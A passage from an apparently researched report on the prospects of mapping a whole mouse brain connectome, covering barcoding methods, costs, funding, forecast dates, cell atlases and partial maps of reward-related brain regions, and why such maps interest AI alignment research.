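neurons would share each one. Software would have to use position to tell them apart. That should usually be possible. If the 267 cell bodies were spread evenly through the brain, they would be more than a millimetre apart, whereas the fragments that need joining are usually much closer together. An axon can run for many millimetres, though, so branches of two neurons with the same barcode will sometimes meet.

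Uneven labelling makes the problem much worse. Of the 298 cell bodies in the sample, only 146 had any tag. Among those 146, each tag appeared in between 15 and 36 percent of cells, with an average of 22 percent. The ideal is 50 percent, because a tag that most cells lack does little to distinguish them. If each tag appears independently in a fraction q of cells, the probability that two cells have the same barcode is

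(q² + (1 − q)²)¹⁸.

The chance that two neurons share a barcode is 1 in 262,144 at q = 0.5, but about 1 in 1,900 at q = 0.22. Matches were even more common in the sample, where 20 of the 10,585 possible pairs among the 146 labelled cells matched, or about 1 in 530. Most of the cells in these pairs had only one tag. At a rate of 1 in 530, a neuron in a fully labelled mouse brain would on average share its barcode with about 130,000 others, compared with 267 at q = 0.5.

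This figure is compatible with the 100,000 barcodes that E11 Bio advertises, though the two look very different. Park and colleagues observed 131 different barcodes and used simulations to estimate that a million labelled cells would have about 100,000. Many of those barcodes would be rare, while large numbers of cells would share the common ones. In the same simulations, half the cells had a unique barcode only when there were no more than about 5,150 cells. With ideal labelling, the limit was 160,000 cells.

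These calculations treat each tag as either on or off. PRISM's software also uses the strength of each tag's signal, which can distinguish two cells with the same set of tags, so the method should perform somewhat better than calculated.

Park and colleagues suggest that 30 tags could give every cell in a mouse brain its own barcode. With ideal labelling, 30 tags would allow about 1.07 billion combinations, enough to give roughly 94 percent of neurons a unique barcode. If each tag still appeared in only 22 percent of cells, each neuron would share its barcode with about 230 others, so the 30 tags would distinguish neurons about as well as 18 ideal ones. Making the labelling more even may therefore be as valuable as inventing new tags. In a 2024 roadmap, Payne aimed to increase both barcode diversity and imaged volume about tenfold each year.

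### From small samples to a whole brain

PRISM's first large obstacle is reaching every neuron. The hippocampus experiment used an injection into one small region, and about half the cell bodies there showed no tags. A connectome must include the unlabelled neurons too, so E11 Bio proposes combining barcodes with a stain that shows all the tissue, as LICONN does, and expanding the tissue more. The experiment did neither. It also did not test how accurately small spines can be traced. Spines are tiny bumps on dendrites that receive many of a mammal's excitatory synapses, so missing them would leave many connections out of the wiring diagram.

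PRISM's most distinctive advantage is its ability to cross gaps, but this is largely unproven. Park and colleagues reconnected neurons across simulated gaps of up to hundreds of micrometres, but assumed that the software had traced every fragment on either side perfectly. Accuracy fell as the gaps grew, because there were more fragments to confuse. At real gaps in a whole brain, the tracing would be imperfect and there would be many more fragments to choose between.

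Payne and colleagues point out that nobody has used electron microscopy to trace neurons through a block of sliced tissue measuring even one millimetre in all three dimensions. A mouse brain has about 500 times that volume. PATHFINDER makes fewer errors where the images are good, but nobody has shown that it can trace axons across the missing slices and cracks that a whole-brain dataset is likely to contain.

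An alignment project could proofread the steering subsystem first instead of waiting for the whole brain. If Byrnes is right that this subsystem is about 4 percent of the brain, and if effort is proportional to volume, Google's implied total of 3,600 person-years would shrink to about 140. The true figure would be higher, because people would also have to trace axons from the Thought Assessors and the cortex back to their cells outside the region. But at a few times FlyWire's effort, proofreading the reward circuits would be manageable once somebody had imaged and segmented the brain.

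## Money, projects and announced completion dates

Estimates of the cost of mapping a mouse brain range from $10 million to more than $20 billion, and announced completion dates range from 2029 to the 2040s. Cost affects the date because a single wealthy donor could pay for a $30 million map, while a $10 billion map would probably need money from several governments.

### The price of one mouse brain

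Most discussions start from Wellcome's 2023 estimate for one mouse connectome made with electron microscopes. The breakdown below combines accounts of that estimate by Payne and Asimov Press.

| Stage | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | 5 years | $200–300 million |
| Alignment and segmentation | 2 years | $800 million |
| Proofreading | 7–15 years | $7–21 billion |
| Total | 14–22 years if nothing overlaps | about $8–22 billion |

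Accounts of the estimate differ. Payne also says the proofreading would cost $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, or $14–30 billion in total. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* puts the whole project at $10 billion over about 15 years. Wellcome gives about 100,000 person-years of labour, but Mineault and colleagues attribute 300,000 to a million to the same report. A budget of $7–21 billion could cover either figure, at $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year for Wellcome's or a little over $20,000 for Mineault's.

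Proofreading is by far the largest cost on any of these readings, so the estimate is out of date now that tracing software has improved. Google's recent results imply about 3,600 person-years of proofreading for a mouse brain. At $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, that would cost about $250–760 million and bring the whole project to roughly $1.4–1.9 billion. Segmentation might then be the most expensive stage. Zanichelli and colleagues also think recent software has cut the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging, at least for cubic-millimetre pieces of mammalian brain.

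The Harvard-led project to map 10 cubic millimetres provides a rough check on the price. According to The Transmitter, its two federal grants paid $3.3 million and $1.1 million in 2024. Five years at that rate would cost $22 million, and a mouse brain is 50 times larger than the volume being mapped, which gives $1.1 billion. That figure leaves out proofreading every neuron and the computing that Google contributes without federal money. One to two billion dollars therefore seems about right for a project that used electron microscopes and today's software.

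Human brains would still be too expensive to map. Mineault and colleagues scale Wellcome's estimate up by volume and get $20–59 trillion. Even if a mouse brain cost $1.4 billion, a human brain would cost more than $3 trillion. Mapping only the human steering subsystem, which is about a hundred times the size of a mouse brain, would cost at least $140 billion.

### Getting down to $30 million

E11 Bio wants to make a mouse connectome a hundred times cheaper by 2029, which would reduce Wellcome's estimate to $80–220 million. Payne expects expansion microscopy to cut imaging costs by 90%, more efficient software to cut segmentation costs by 90–99%, and protein barcodes to remove most of the proofreading. If all of this worked and proofreading became free, imaging would cost about $30 million and segmentation $8–80 million.

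Marblestone and Payne's proposal for IFP is cheaper still, at $150 million for five brains, or $30 million each. About $50 million would buy microscopes, robots and storage, and the other $100 million would cover staff, materials and computing for five years. The price per brain is low partly because all five share the equipment. Payne thinks that once a project has paid for its equipment and development, each further mouse brain might cost tens of millions of dollars, or perhaps as little as $10 million.

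The budget leaves almost no room for human proofreading. Spending the entire $30 million on proofreaders, at $100,000 per person-year, would buy 300 person-years, or about 31 seconds per neuron. FlyWire's proofreaders needed up to 28 minutes per neuron in a much simpler brain. The $30 million figure is therefore realistic only if barcodes and software correct nearly all the errors, and nobody has yet shown that they can do this in a large piece of tissue.

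The spending schedule is also tight. Marblestone and Payne ask Congress for $30 million a year and promise the first mouse by the end of the second year, when the project would have received $60 million. Buying all the equipment by then would leave $10 million for two years of running costs, which average $20 million a year in the budget. Either Congress would have to pay more at the start or the first mouse would probably be late.

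### Cost per neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, and that recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. These figures cover everything from preparing the tissue to proofreading. The table compares them with the proposals for a mouse connectome.

| Map | Cost per neuron | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, 1986 | $16,500 | $5 million |
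| Zebrafish larva | about $100 | $10 million |
| Mouse at the zebrafish price | $100 | $7 billion |
| Mouse, Wellcome's estimate | $115–315 | $8–22 billion |
| Mouse, electron microscopes and current software | $20–27 | $1.4–1.9 billion |
| Mouse, after a hundredfold cut | $1.15–3.15 | $80–220 million |
| Mouse, Marblestone and Payne's average | $0.43 | $30 million |

From the worm in 1986 to the zebrafish in 2025, the cost per neuron fell by a factor of 165, halving about every 5.3 years. At that rate, a mouse connectome would cost $1 billion in about 2040 and $30 million in about 2067. Marblestone and Payne's plan therefore depends on the cost falling much faster than it has so far. Such accelerations do happen, and a new method such as barcoding could cause one, but we can't predict when from a trend based on only two species.

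Cost per neuron also understates the cost of a mouse connectome, because each mouse neuron comes with far more tissue than a zebrafish neuron. At the zebrafish price per cubic millimetre, a mouse would cost about $60 billion. MICrONS was a $100 million programme, according to the technology news site GeekWire, and 500 times that is $50 billion. Both figures are much too high as forecasts, because small projects carry large fixed costs and MICrONS also paid for recordings of living neurons and research on machine learning. But no team has yet mapped brain tissue at anything like the prices in the lower half of the table.

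### Who is paying

The largest American programme is BRAIN CONNECTS, run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Januszewski describes it as $150 million divided among 11 projects. That would pay for all five brains in Marblestone and Payne's cost estimate, if the estimate is right, but BRAIN CONNECTS funds the development of methods. A whole-brain project would need a new and much larger award.

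In August 2025 the Allen Institute won an award for expansion microscopy, now worth $4.26 million, to show that pieces of tissue larger than a cubic millimetre can expand 16-fold, as the LICONN method requires. HigherGov lists the award's duration as two years and nine months.

NIH has been an unreliable source of money. The government cancelled Harvard's grants in 2025, though it later moved to restore many of them. Harvard offered to cover up to 80 percent of the lost funding, but only until June 2026. The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026) reports that a new funding opportunity gave researchers about a month to apply, which one former recipient called "crazy". Mapping a whole mouse brain would need steady funding for most of a decade, because a team that stopped halfway through cutting a brain would struggle to keep its specialists.

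The National Science Foundation (NSF), which Marblestone and Payne want to pay for their project, has chosen to fund a shared imaging centre instead. In September 2026, the University of Vermont's *UVM Launches $19 Million National Observatory to Unlock Secrets of Neurobiology* announced the five-year NSF award. Davi Bock, whose laboratory imaged the fly brain for FlyWire, will lead the centre. It will serve scientists who don't have microscopes like its own, and their subjects may include sharks' eyes and single-celled parasites as well as brains. The Transmitter reports that Bock wants to spend the next part of his career on smaller, comparative projects rather than another "Mount Everest" connectome.

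Bock's choice matters somewhat because he was among the scientists who argued for a mouse connectome in *The Mind of a Mouse*, but it doesn't mean he thinks the goal is impossible. Many small datasets can answer questions that one enormous dataset can't, and Wellcome says a mouse connectome would be most useful alongside maps of many smaller pieces of mouse brain. The centre will also train people and improve software that a mouse project could use. But it will take up some of Bock's time, and he is one of the few people who have imaged a whole brain. Its budget of $3.8 million a year is about an eighth of what Marblestone and Payne are asking for.

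In Britain, the Medical Research Council's laboratory in Cambridge has a connectomics programme to work up from small vertebrates to the mouse. UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* lists understanding memory and building better AI among its motives. Wellcome recommends investing in the technology before anyone commits to a whole mouse connectome, to reduce uncertainty about cost and time.

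Private donors support E11 Bio and can move faster than a government. Companies are less likely to pay for a complete map. Marblestone and Payne argue that no drug company could capture most of the benefits of a map that everyone can use for free. Google already contributes staff and computing, and $1.5 billion is small compared with what AI companies spend on data centres. But an AI company that expects to build transformative AI within a few years has little commercial reason to fund a map that would arrive afterwards.

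### The announced dates

In Simons Foundation's *The Connected Connectome Part 2* (2021), John Ngai, the director of NIH's BRAIN Initiative, thought that work on a whole mouse brain couldn't begin for at least five years and would take a decade or two with the technology of the time. NIH has since said, in a call for applications reproduced by NJIT (the New Jersey Institute of Technology), that it expects the methods it funds to make brain-wide mapping possible within five years of a project's end. For the two 10-cubic-millimetre projects, that means by about 2033.

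| Forecast | What it covers | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, December 2024 | A mouse connectome made with light microscopes | By the end of 2029 |
| IFP | A segmented male mouse, two years after funding starts | Autumn 2029, if money arrives in October 2027 |
| NJIT (NIH's call) | Methods able to map a whole brain | By about 2033 |
| Wellcome, 2023 | A mouse connectome made with electron microscopes | 2033–2038 |
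| Simons Foundation (Ngai, 2021) | A whole mouse brain | 2031–2046 |

The last range is wide because Ngai's decade or two could start in 2021 or when the mapping does.

The earliest dates come from people developing a new method and looking for money to use it. They may be right, and they know the method better than anyone else, but they have a reason to describe the best case. The later dates come mostly from funders and are goals as much as predictions. Wellcome, for example, set out when a mouse connectome should be finished if somebody invested in the necessary technology.

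Researchers outside these projects have been more cautious. In April 2025 The New York Times reported that mapping a whole mouse brain would take decades or even centuries with existing methods, so finishing in about ten years would depend on new techniques. The Science Museum's *The most complete map of a brain is unveiled today* describes NIH's plan as about four years of feasibility studies before mapping the entire brain. On that schedule, the main project would start in about 2029, the year Payne expected to finish.

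### Testing E11 Bio's date

Payne's forecast is unusually easy to check because he gave a rule along with it. E11 Bio aimed to increase the volume it imaged about tenfold every year. The pilot experiment that he announced in December 2024 covered about 0.01 cubic millimetres, and a mouse brain is 50,000 times larger. The time needed is

log₁₀(50,000) ≈ 4.7 years,

so the rule does lead to a whole mouse brain in the late summer of 2029. It also sets targets along the way: 0.1 cubic millimetres by the end of 2025, 1 by the end of 2026, 10 by the end of 2027 and 100 by the end of 2028.

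Park and colleagues' 2025 paper described the 0.01-cubic-millimetre sample, not one ten times larger, so the growth seems to have started at least a year late. The Allen Institute's award suggests that the later targets are ambitious too. Under it, the institute aims to expand pieces of tissue larger than a cubic millimetre, which HigherGov describes as about ten times the state of the art. If the work began in August 2025, it will end in about May 2028, when E11 Bio should have reached about 25 cubic millimetres under its own rule. The Allen Institute is also working only on expansion, whereas E11 Bio has to stain, image and trace the tissue as well.

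A late start would matter less than slower growth. The table below assumes that the volume was still 0.01 cubic millimetres at the end of 2025.

| Growth in volume each year | Years to reach a whole mouse brain | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 4.7 | 2030 |
| Fivefold | 6.7 | 2032 |
| Threefold | 9.8 | 2035 |
| Twofold | 15.6 | 2041 |

Tenfold growth is possible for a year or two while a laboratory moves from a general-purpose microscope to a fast one. After that, growth depends on money to buy more machines. Marblestone and Payne plan a 50-fold increase, from 10 to 500 cubic millimetres, during their project's second year.

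Past projects also suggest there will be delays after the imaging ends. The fly brain took six years to get from images to a finished map, and the zebrafish larva and the MICrONS cube still need proofreading years after their images came out. Software has improved a great deal since those projects started, so a mouse team might not have to wait as long, but it would be the first to try this on a whole mammalian brain.

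### An early, a middle and a late date

The early, middle and late dates below for M, the date when the first proofread whole-brain map is ready to use, are judgements based on the costs, projects and forecasts above. M has perhaps a 10% chance of falling before the early date, a 50% chance of falling before the middle date and a 10% chance of falling after the late date.

| | Date for M | What would have to happen |
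|---|---|---|
| Early | 2031 | Barcoding works in large samples, and a well-funded project starts by early 2028 |
| Middle | 2037 | The pilots succeed, and governments or donors pay for a project costing about $1–2 billion |
| Late | 2050 | The pilots run into trouble, and no whole-brain project starts until the 2030s |

The early date assumes that E11 Bio's method succeeds, but not on its original schedule. Tenfold growth from the end of 2025 would produce a whole brain in 2030, and one more year would be very little time for proofreading and repairs. Marblestone and Payne's plan leads to a similar date. If funding started in October 2027 and the first mouse connectome were finished two years late, it would be ready in the autumn of 2031. Both routes need nearly everything to go right, including getting funding before the method has been shown to work on a large sample.

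The middle date is based on the more conventional path. The current NIH projects end in 2028. If it then took two years to win a large award and build the microscopes, imaging could run from 2030 to 2035. Segmentation and proofreading could start as soon as the first images arrived, but correcting the long axons would have to wait until most of the brain was ready and could easily take another two years. The resulting date is at the late end of Wellcome's range, which seems fair for a project that nobody has yet funded.

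The late date is based on the assumption that the money arrives in 2033 and the work then takes 17 years, which Asimov Press reports as the upper end of Wellcome's estimate. Software should shorten the proofreading, but a damaged brain or a cancelled grant could use up the time saved. The map could take even longer if funders agree with Bock that smaller projects are a better use of their money.

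All three dates assume that people still plan and run the work while AI does more and more of the tracing. AI that could do most of the research might finish the map much sooner, but by then transformative AI would already have arrived.

Within about a year, it should be clearer whether the early or the middle date is more likely. If E11 Bio or another group publishes a barcoded, accurately traced sample of 10 cubic millimetres by the end of 2027, the early date will look much more likely. If the largest such sample is still below one cubic millimetre, the 2031 date will be almost impossible to meet.

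## Cell atlases and partial maps that could come sooner

A whole mouse connectome may not exist until 2037 or later, but alignment researchers can already use some of what it would contain. Biologists have catalogued most of the mouse brain's cell types and traced thousands of individual axons across it. A project could also map the synapses of the steering regions alone, at a fraction of the cost of mapping the whole brain.

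### Catalogues of cells

To make a cell atlas, researchers separate brain tissue into single cells or cell nuclei and attach a different molecular tag to the RNA from each one. Sequencing the RNA shows which genes each cell was using, and software groups cells with similar patterns into types. Separating the cells destroys the tissue, so researchers also detect the RNA of selected genes in intact slices, which shows where each type is located.

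The first such atlas of a whole mammalian brain came out in December 2023. It took six years, covered 32 million cells and distinguished more than 5,300 cell types (Siegel, 2023, *Scientists unveil first complete cellular map of adult mouse brain*). A later atlas covers the basal ganglia, which include some of the likely Thought Assessor sites on Byrnes's list (Allen Institute, *Scientists create landmark cellular atlas*). Others follow the brain as it develops, in species from mouse to human (NOMIS Foundation, 2025, *Scientists complete first drafts of developing mammalian brain cell atlases*).

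An atlas helps someone studying drives mainly by showing which cells make each neuropeptide and which have receptors for it. For example, hundreds of cell populations in the steering subsystem have the receptor for GLP-1, the hormone that newer obesity drugs imitate. But an atlas can't show which cells excite a hunger neuron or what that neuron then does.

A newer atlas covers the switches that turn genes on and off. Wang, Zu and colleagues posted it in February 2026 as *Integrative Single-Cell Epigenomic Atlas Annotates the Regulatory Genome*, and the New York Genome Center announced it in November in Leitner's *Scientists Map How Genes Are Regulated Across the Adult Mouse Brain*. DNA is wound around proteins called histones, and chemical marks on the histones indicate whether the nearby DNA is active or shut down. The researchers used antibodies to find one kind of mark, an enzyme to tag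 the DNA beside it, and a sequencer to read that DNA along with RNA from the same nucleus. They did this for four kinds of mark in 2.5 million nuclei. By combining the results with earlier data, they assigned a regulatory state to 81 percent of the mouse genome.

Experimenters can label or silence one type of cell in a living animal by using a virus carrying a switch that works only in those cells. The atlas could therefore speed up the experiments that have to follow any wiring map. Wang and colleagues sampled nine regions, including the hypothalamus, the amygdala and the main dopamine areas, but not the pons or medulla, which make up about half of the brainstem.

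### Cell types as evidence for a steering subsystem

In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Fei Chen and Evan Macosko of the Broad Institute use cell atlases to argue for Byrnes's division of the brain. They compare the number of neurons in each region with the number of cell types. In the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, mostly the same cell types recur over large areas, but in the hypothalamus and brainstem, most small clusters of neurons have their own types.

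They describe both patterns with a power law,

T = cN^b,

where N is the number of neurons in a region, T is the number of cell types, and c and b are constants. They propose that b is below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. If b were 0.5, a region with 100 times as many neurons would have 10 times as many types. If b were 1.2, it would have about 250 times as many.

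They think this is because a learning algorithm can grow by repeating the same parts, whereas every inborn behaviour needs its own circuit. The circuit for swallowing, for instance, has to contract dozens of muscles in order while monitoring breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway, and it can't be reused to regulate thirst.

The difference in diversity is real, and the people who found it weren't trying to confirm Byrnes's theory. Hongkui Zeng, a leader of the 2023 atlas, says in The Scientist's *A cell by cell map of the entire mouse brain* that the researchers had assumed other parts of the brain would resemble the cortex. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern across nine regions. The hypothalamus, the dopamine areas and the amygdala had the most groups of cells found mainly in one place. However, they classified their cells using the Allen Institute's existing atlas, so their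 confirmation is only partly independent.

The data support the division between learning and steering less strongly. Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea and sort the regions by it. They don't state the exponents in the text or test other ways of dividing the brain, and some regions fit awkwardly. The thalamus has many cell types, but they assign it to neither subsystem. The amygdala also has many distinctive cells, although Byrnes thinks it may contain Thought Assessors, which learn.

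A swallowing circuit would also need specialised cells even if it sent no reward signal to the cortex, so counting cell types can't distinguish a reward function from a large collection of reflexes. Stimulation experiments are better evidence. Activating particular groups of cells in rodents can produce thirst, itch or nausea, and electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has made people feel despair or shame. These results show that some steering cells affect motivation, but they don't show how many do or how they train the cortex.

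If Chen and Macosko are right about the cells, a small sample of the hypothalamus would be much less informative than the MICrONS cube of visual cortex, and researchers would have to map every cluster.

### Following single axons

The simplest projection maps come from injecting a tracer into one region and seeing where the labelled axons go. *Combinatorial quantification of distinct neural projections from retrograde tracing* points out that many arrangements of neurons can produce the same map. If a region projects to ten others, it might contain ten groups of neurons with one target each, or a single group whose axons branch to all ten. In principle, each neuron could have any of 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations of targets.

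Tracing whole neurons resolves this. Researchers make a small number of neurons fluoresce, turn the brain transparent, image it with a light microscope and trace each axon to its ends. The Allen Institute and its collaborators had traced more than 1,700 complete mouse neurons by 2021 (Yanny 2021, *Now in stunning, whole-brain resolution*). *From identity to function*, a review of feeding circuits, describes a later project that mapped 7,180 neuropeptide-making neurons in the hypothalamus alone. The researchers sorted the axons into 31 patterns, about half of which lead mainly to the midbrain, pons and medulla. The mice were all male, which limits the map's use for studying maternal behaviour.

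The Allen Institute's work on the locus coeruleus shows how much tracing single neurons can reveal. This brainstem cluster supplies most of the brain with noradrenaline, a chemical messenger involved in arousal and learning. In *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons*, Su, Kosillo and colleagues (2026) put its volume at 0.13 cubic millimetres and its population at about 1,500 noradrenaline neurons. They traced 132 of these neurons. Including all branches, the axons averaged 34 centimetres in length, and the longest reached 70 centimetres. Together the neurons reach nearly everywhere, but most serve mainly one part of the nervous system. Neurons near the top of the cluster project to the forebrain, and those near the bottom project to the hindbrain and spinal cord.

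The researchers also recorded from the neurons while mice chose between two water spouts whose chances of giving a reward kept changing. Neurons that project to the cortex responded to reward prediction errors, as many dopamine neurons do. Rebecca Jordan of the University of Edinburgh said in The Transmitter's *Brain’s blue spot possesses unexpected structure-function ties* that the locus coeruleus could in principle send tailored information to different brain areas.

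When Su and colleagues sequenced RNA from 4,743 of these neurons, a single cluster fitted the data best, with gene activity changing gradually from top to bottom. A cell atlas that counted them as one type would not, on its own, show that they send different signals to different places. The result is also a reason for some caution about counts of cell types, which depend on where software sets the boundaries between them.

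Tracing these axons doesn't show where the prediction error comes from. Other cells must signal to the locus coeruleus that a reward was better than expected, and finding them requires a map of its inputs. The tracing also leaves out the cells that receive the axons' signals. That may matter less here than elsewhere, because the axons spread through large volumes of tissue without clear signs of having particular targets.

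### Reading barcodes with a sequencer

Tracing axons from images is slow. MAPseq, short for multiplexed analysis of projections by sequencing, avoids it by giving each neuron an RNA barcode:

1. Researchers inject a region with a mixture of viruses, each carrying a random sequence about 30 RNA letters long. With four possible letters, there are 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, sequences. The mixture contains only a tiny sample of them, but enough that two neurons rarely receive the same one.
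2. Each infected neuron makes many copies of its barcode, and a carrier protein takes them along the axon.
3. After a day or two, researchers remove the brain, cut the source region and possible target regions into pieces, and extract the RNA from each piece.
4. They sequence the barcodes. If one turns up in the hypothalamus and also in pieces of the midbrain and medulla, a single neuron in the hypothalamus probably reaches both.

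BARseq can show each neuron's exact position and type as well as its targets. Researchers keep the source region as thin slices instead of grinding it up, then read the barcodes under a microscope by adding one fluorescent letter at a time. They can also measure the activity of selected genes in the same slices to identify each neuron's type.

The synapses disappear in step 3. Su and colleagues, who used MAPseq to check their tracing, give the resolution of MAPseq as about one millimetre. Finding a barcode in a piece of tissue that size shows that an axon was there, but the axon might have contacted any of the many thousands of neurons in the piece or just passed through. The barcode also stays in the cell that made it, so nothing links it to the cell on the other side of a synapse.

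MAPseq and BARseq are better suited to comparing animals. *Conserved and specialized features of thalamocortical wiring revealed by single-cell projection mapping* (Fan, Scott and colleagues, 2026) compared the wiring from thalamus to cortex in mice and marmosets, which are small monkeys. The same comparison between the hypothalamus of a mouse and a prairie vole could identify projections that only the vole has, years before anyone makes a connectome of either animal. Researchers could repeat it in enough voles to distinguish features of the species from individual variation.

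### A connectome of the steering regions alone

Researchers will probably still need to map a reward circuit's synapses to find out what it computes, but not those of the whole brain. A mouse's hypothalamus is about 10.4 cubic millimetres, its midbrain about 30, and its pons and medulla together about 33, not counting the larger fibre bundles.

Much of the brainstem has little to do with drives, so a project could map only selected clusters of neurons. The locus coeruleus takes up only about 0.03 percent of the brain. Other candidates include the ventral tegmental area, which contains many of the dopamine neurons, and the periaqueductal grey, which helps to control defensive behaviour. The table's figure of about 10 cubic millimetres for all such clusters together is a guess.

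The other numbers are the whole-brain estimates scaled down by volume, assuming electron microscopes that record 150 million voxels a second at 10 nanometres and proofreading with Google's current software.

| Part of the mouse brain | Volume (mm³) | Share of brain | Imaging (machine-years) | Proofreading (person-years) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothalamus | 10 | 2–2.5% | 2 | 75 | $29–40 million |
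| Hypothalamus and selected brainstem clusters | about 20 | 4–5% | 4 | 140 | $56–76 million |
| Hypothalamus and whole brainstem | 74 | 15–18% | 16 | 530 | $210–280 million |
| All of these, plus striatum, septum, pallidum and much of the amygdala | 119 | 24–28% | 25 | 860 | $330–450 million |
| Whole brain | 500 | 100% | 106 | 3,600 | $1.4–1.9 billion |

Byrnes's estimate that the steering subsystem is about 4 percent of the brain applies to humans, who have proportionally much more cortex than mice. The hypothalamus and brainstem make up at least 15 percent of a mouse's brain, so proofreading them in full would take about 530 person-years, compared with 140 if they made up 4 percent.

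The mouse hypothalamus is about the same size as the pieces that the two 10-cubic-millimetre projects are already trying to map elsewhere in the brain. The Harvard-led project's federal grants total roughly $22 million, so an estimate of $29–40 million for a fully proofread hypothalamus seems reasonable, although fixed costs make estimates based on volume less reliable for small pieces.

If a team took over the equipment from one of those projects when it ends in 2028, two microscopes could image a hypothalamus in just over a year, and 25 people could proofread it in three years. Allowing for some delay, the map might be ready in 2032 or 2033, four or five years before the middle date for a whole brain. Nobody has funded such a project, but it would need no new imaging method, and a single donor could afford it.

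Mapping five hypothalami of this size with electron microscopes would cost about $145–200 million, similar to the $150 million that Marblestone and Payne budget for five whole brains. Their plan would produce far more data if barcoding works, but electron microscopy would be a safer way to get the part of the comparison that matters most for drives.

A human version would be harder. *A high-resolution in vivo magnetic resonance imaging atlas* gives the average human hypothalamus a volume of 833 cubic millimetres, more than a whole mouse brain. It puts the medial preoptic nucleus at only 8.8 cubic millimetres, which is small enough to map with existing microscopes. This nucleus is one of the most interesting human targets because Byrnes guesses that the signal for "another person" comes from this part of the hypothalamus. A sample would be difficult to obtain, though, because the best human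 samples so far came from surgery on the cortex, and surgeons don't remove healthy pieces of the hypothalamus.

### Axons that enter and leave

The main weakness of a partial map is that it cuts off every axon that crosses its edge, and the steering regions exchange signals with the whole brain. The locus coeruleus is an extreme case. Its average neuron has 34 centimetres of axon, and a map of the cluster alone would contain almost none of it. A map of the hypothalamus would show thousands of incoming axons making synapses, but not where most of them came from.

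Outgoing axons are easier to handle because their cell bodies are inside the map. If molecular labels identify a cell's type, researchers can look up where cells of that type usually project. *Brain-wide correspondence of neuronal epigenomics and distant projections* links 33,034 neurons in 32 regions, including the hypothalamus, to 24 distant targets. Such a lookup would give the likely target region but not the cells contacted there, and it would work badly for populations like the locus coeruleus if the labels assigned all their cells to a single type.

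Axons that enter the mapped region from elsewhere need to be labeled at their source. Before the animal's death, researchers could inject the amygdala, the septum and several areas of cortex with viruses that carry different protein tags. The tags would travel down the axons, and the finished map would show which synapses came from which region. Another method starts at the receiving cell and works backward. *Unveiling Hypothalamic Molecular Signatures via Retrograde Viral Tracing and Single-Cell Transcriptomics* describes a virus that crosses synapses from a chosen type of hypothalamic neuron into the cells upstream, whose RNA researchers then sequence. But the virus can cross more than one synapse, so an infected cell may not be a direct partner.

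Protein barcodes might identify the individual cells. A barcode fills the whole neuron, so a microscope could read it in the cell body, which is about 10 micrometres across. Voxels one micrometre wide would be enough, and covering a whole brain would take one-millionth as many of them as 10-nanometre voxels. Researchers could image the hypothalamus finely and the rest of the brain coarsely, then match each incoming axon to a cell body with the same barcode. Nobody has tried this, and too many neurons would share each of PRISM's current barcodes. Injecting a separate tag into each source region would narrow the search.

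Byrnes's theory suggests what a partial map can leave out. If a Thought Assessor learns from thousands of cortical axons, their exact origins mostly reflect one mouse's experience, and an engineer would replace those axons with inputs from an AI anyway. The connections from the Thought Assessors to the hypothalamus and brainstem matter much more, which is a reason to include the amygdala and septum despite the extra cost. But a project that drew its boundaries this way would rely on the theory it was supposed to test. If social drives depend on specific inborn wiring in the cortex, the map would leave out the evidence. Labelling axons from a wide range of cortical areas would give researchers some chance of noticing such wiring.

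## From a wiring diagram to a working model

With a proofread map of a mouse's hypothalamus, or of its whole brain, researchers might be able to trace a path from neurons that respond to a crying pup to neurons that make the mother fetch it. They still couldn't say how strongly she would respond, or whether hunger would change her behaviour. Working out such details takes up much of L, the lag between a finished map and its use in an AI system.

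### What the wiring leaves out

Circuits with the same wiring can behave very differently. A synapse may be weak or strong, and ion channels in the receiving neuron determine whether that neuron fires once, in bursts or not at all. Chemicals called neuromodulators, such as dopamine, can also alter the whole circuit at once. Researchers could recover some of this information by labelling molecules in the preserved tissue.

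| Missing information | Could preserved tissue supply it? |
|---|---|
| Whether a synapse excites or inhibits | Mostly, from labels or from software that infers the neurotransmitter |
| Strength of each synapse | Partly, from its size and its receptors |
| Ion channels | Partly: labels can show which channels a cell has, but not how the cell behaves electrically |
| Gap junctions | Yes, with the right label |
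| Neuromodulators and neuropeptides | Partly: labels can show which cells make and detect them, but not when cells release them |
| Rules by which synapses change | No, this takes experiments on living neurons |

Synaptic strength is the most encouraging of these. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a study that combined electrical recordings from slices of mouse cortex with electron microscopy and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger.

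Neuropeptides are harder to label. Mice make them from about 40 to 45 genes, and labels would have to cover their receptors too, but a method described in 2024 showed just over 20 different proteins in one sample of mouse brain. This shortfall matters most in the hypothalamus, which relies heavily on neuropeptides.

### The worm after 40 years

Researchers have had the roundworm's wiring diagram since 1986, but they still can't simulate everything the worm does. OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, produced a simulated worm that crawls. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the nervous system to the body but not back. In BAAIWorm, introduced in 2024, they pass in both directions. It models 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons in fine detail, and the simulated animal zigzags toward an attractive chemical much as a real worm does.

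BAAIWorm's developers had to guess a lot. They checked their model neurons against electrical recordings from only five real ones, then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled that of living worms. Many different settings could produce this resemblance, so it doesn't prove that the synapses are right.

Missing chemistry probably explains some of the difficulty. In a 2023 experiment, researchers activated worm neurons with light and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals outside synapses. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and in late 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included them.

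One alternative is to ignore the biology and train a neural network on recordings of brain activity. With data from 284 worms, such a network could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. Predicting two minutes of activity would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, if accuracy keeps improving with more data at the same rate.

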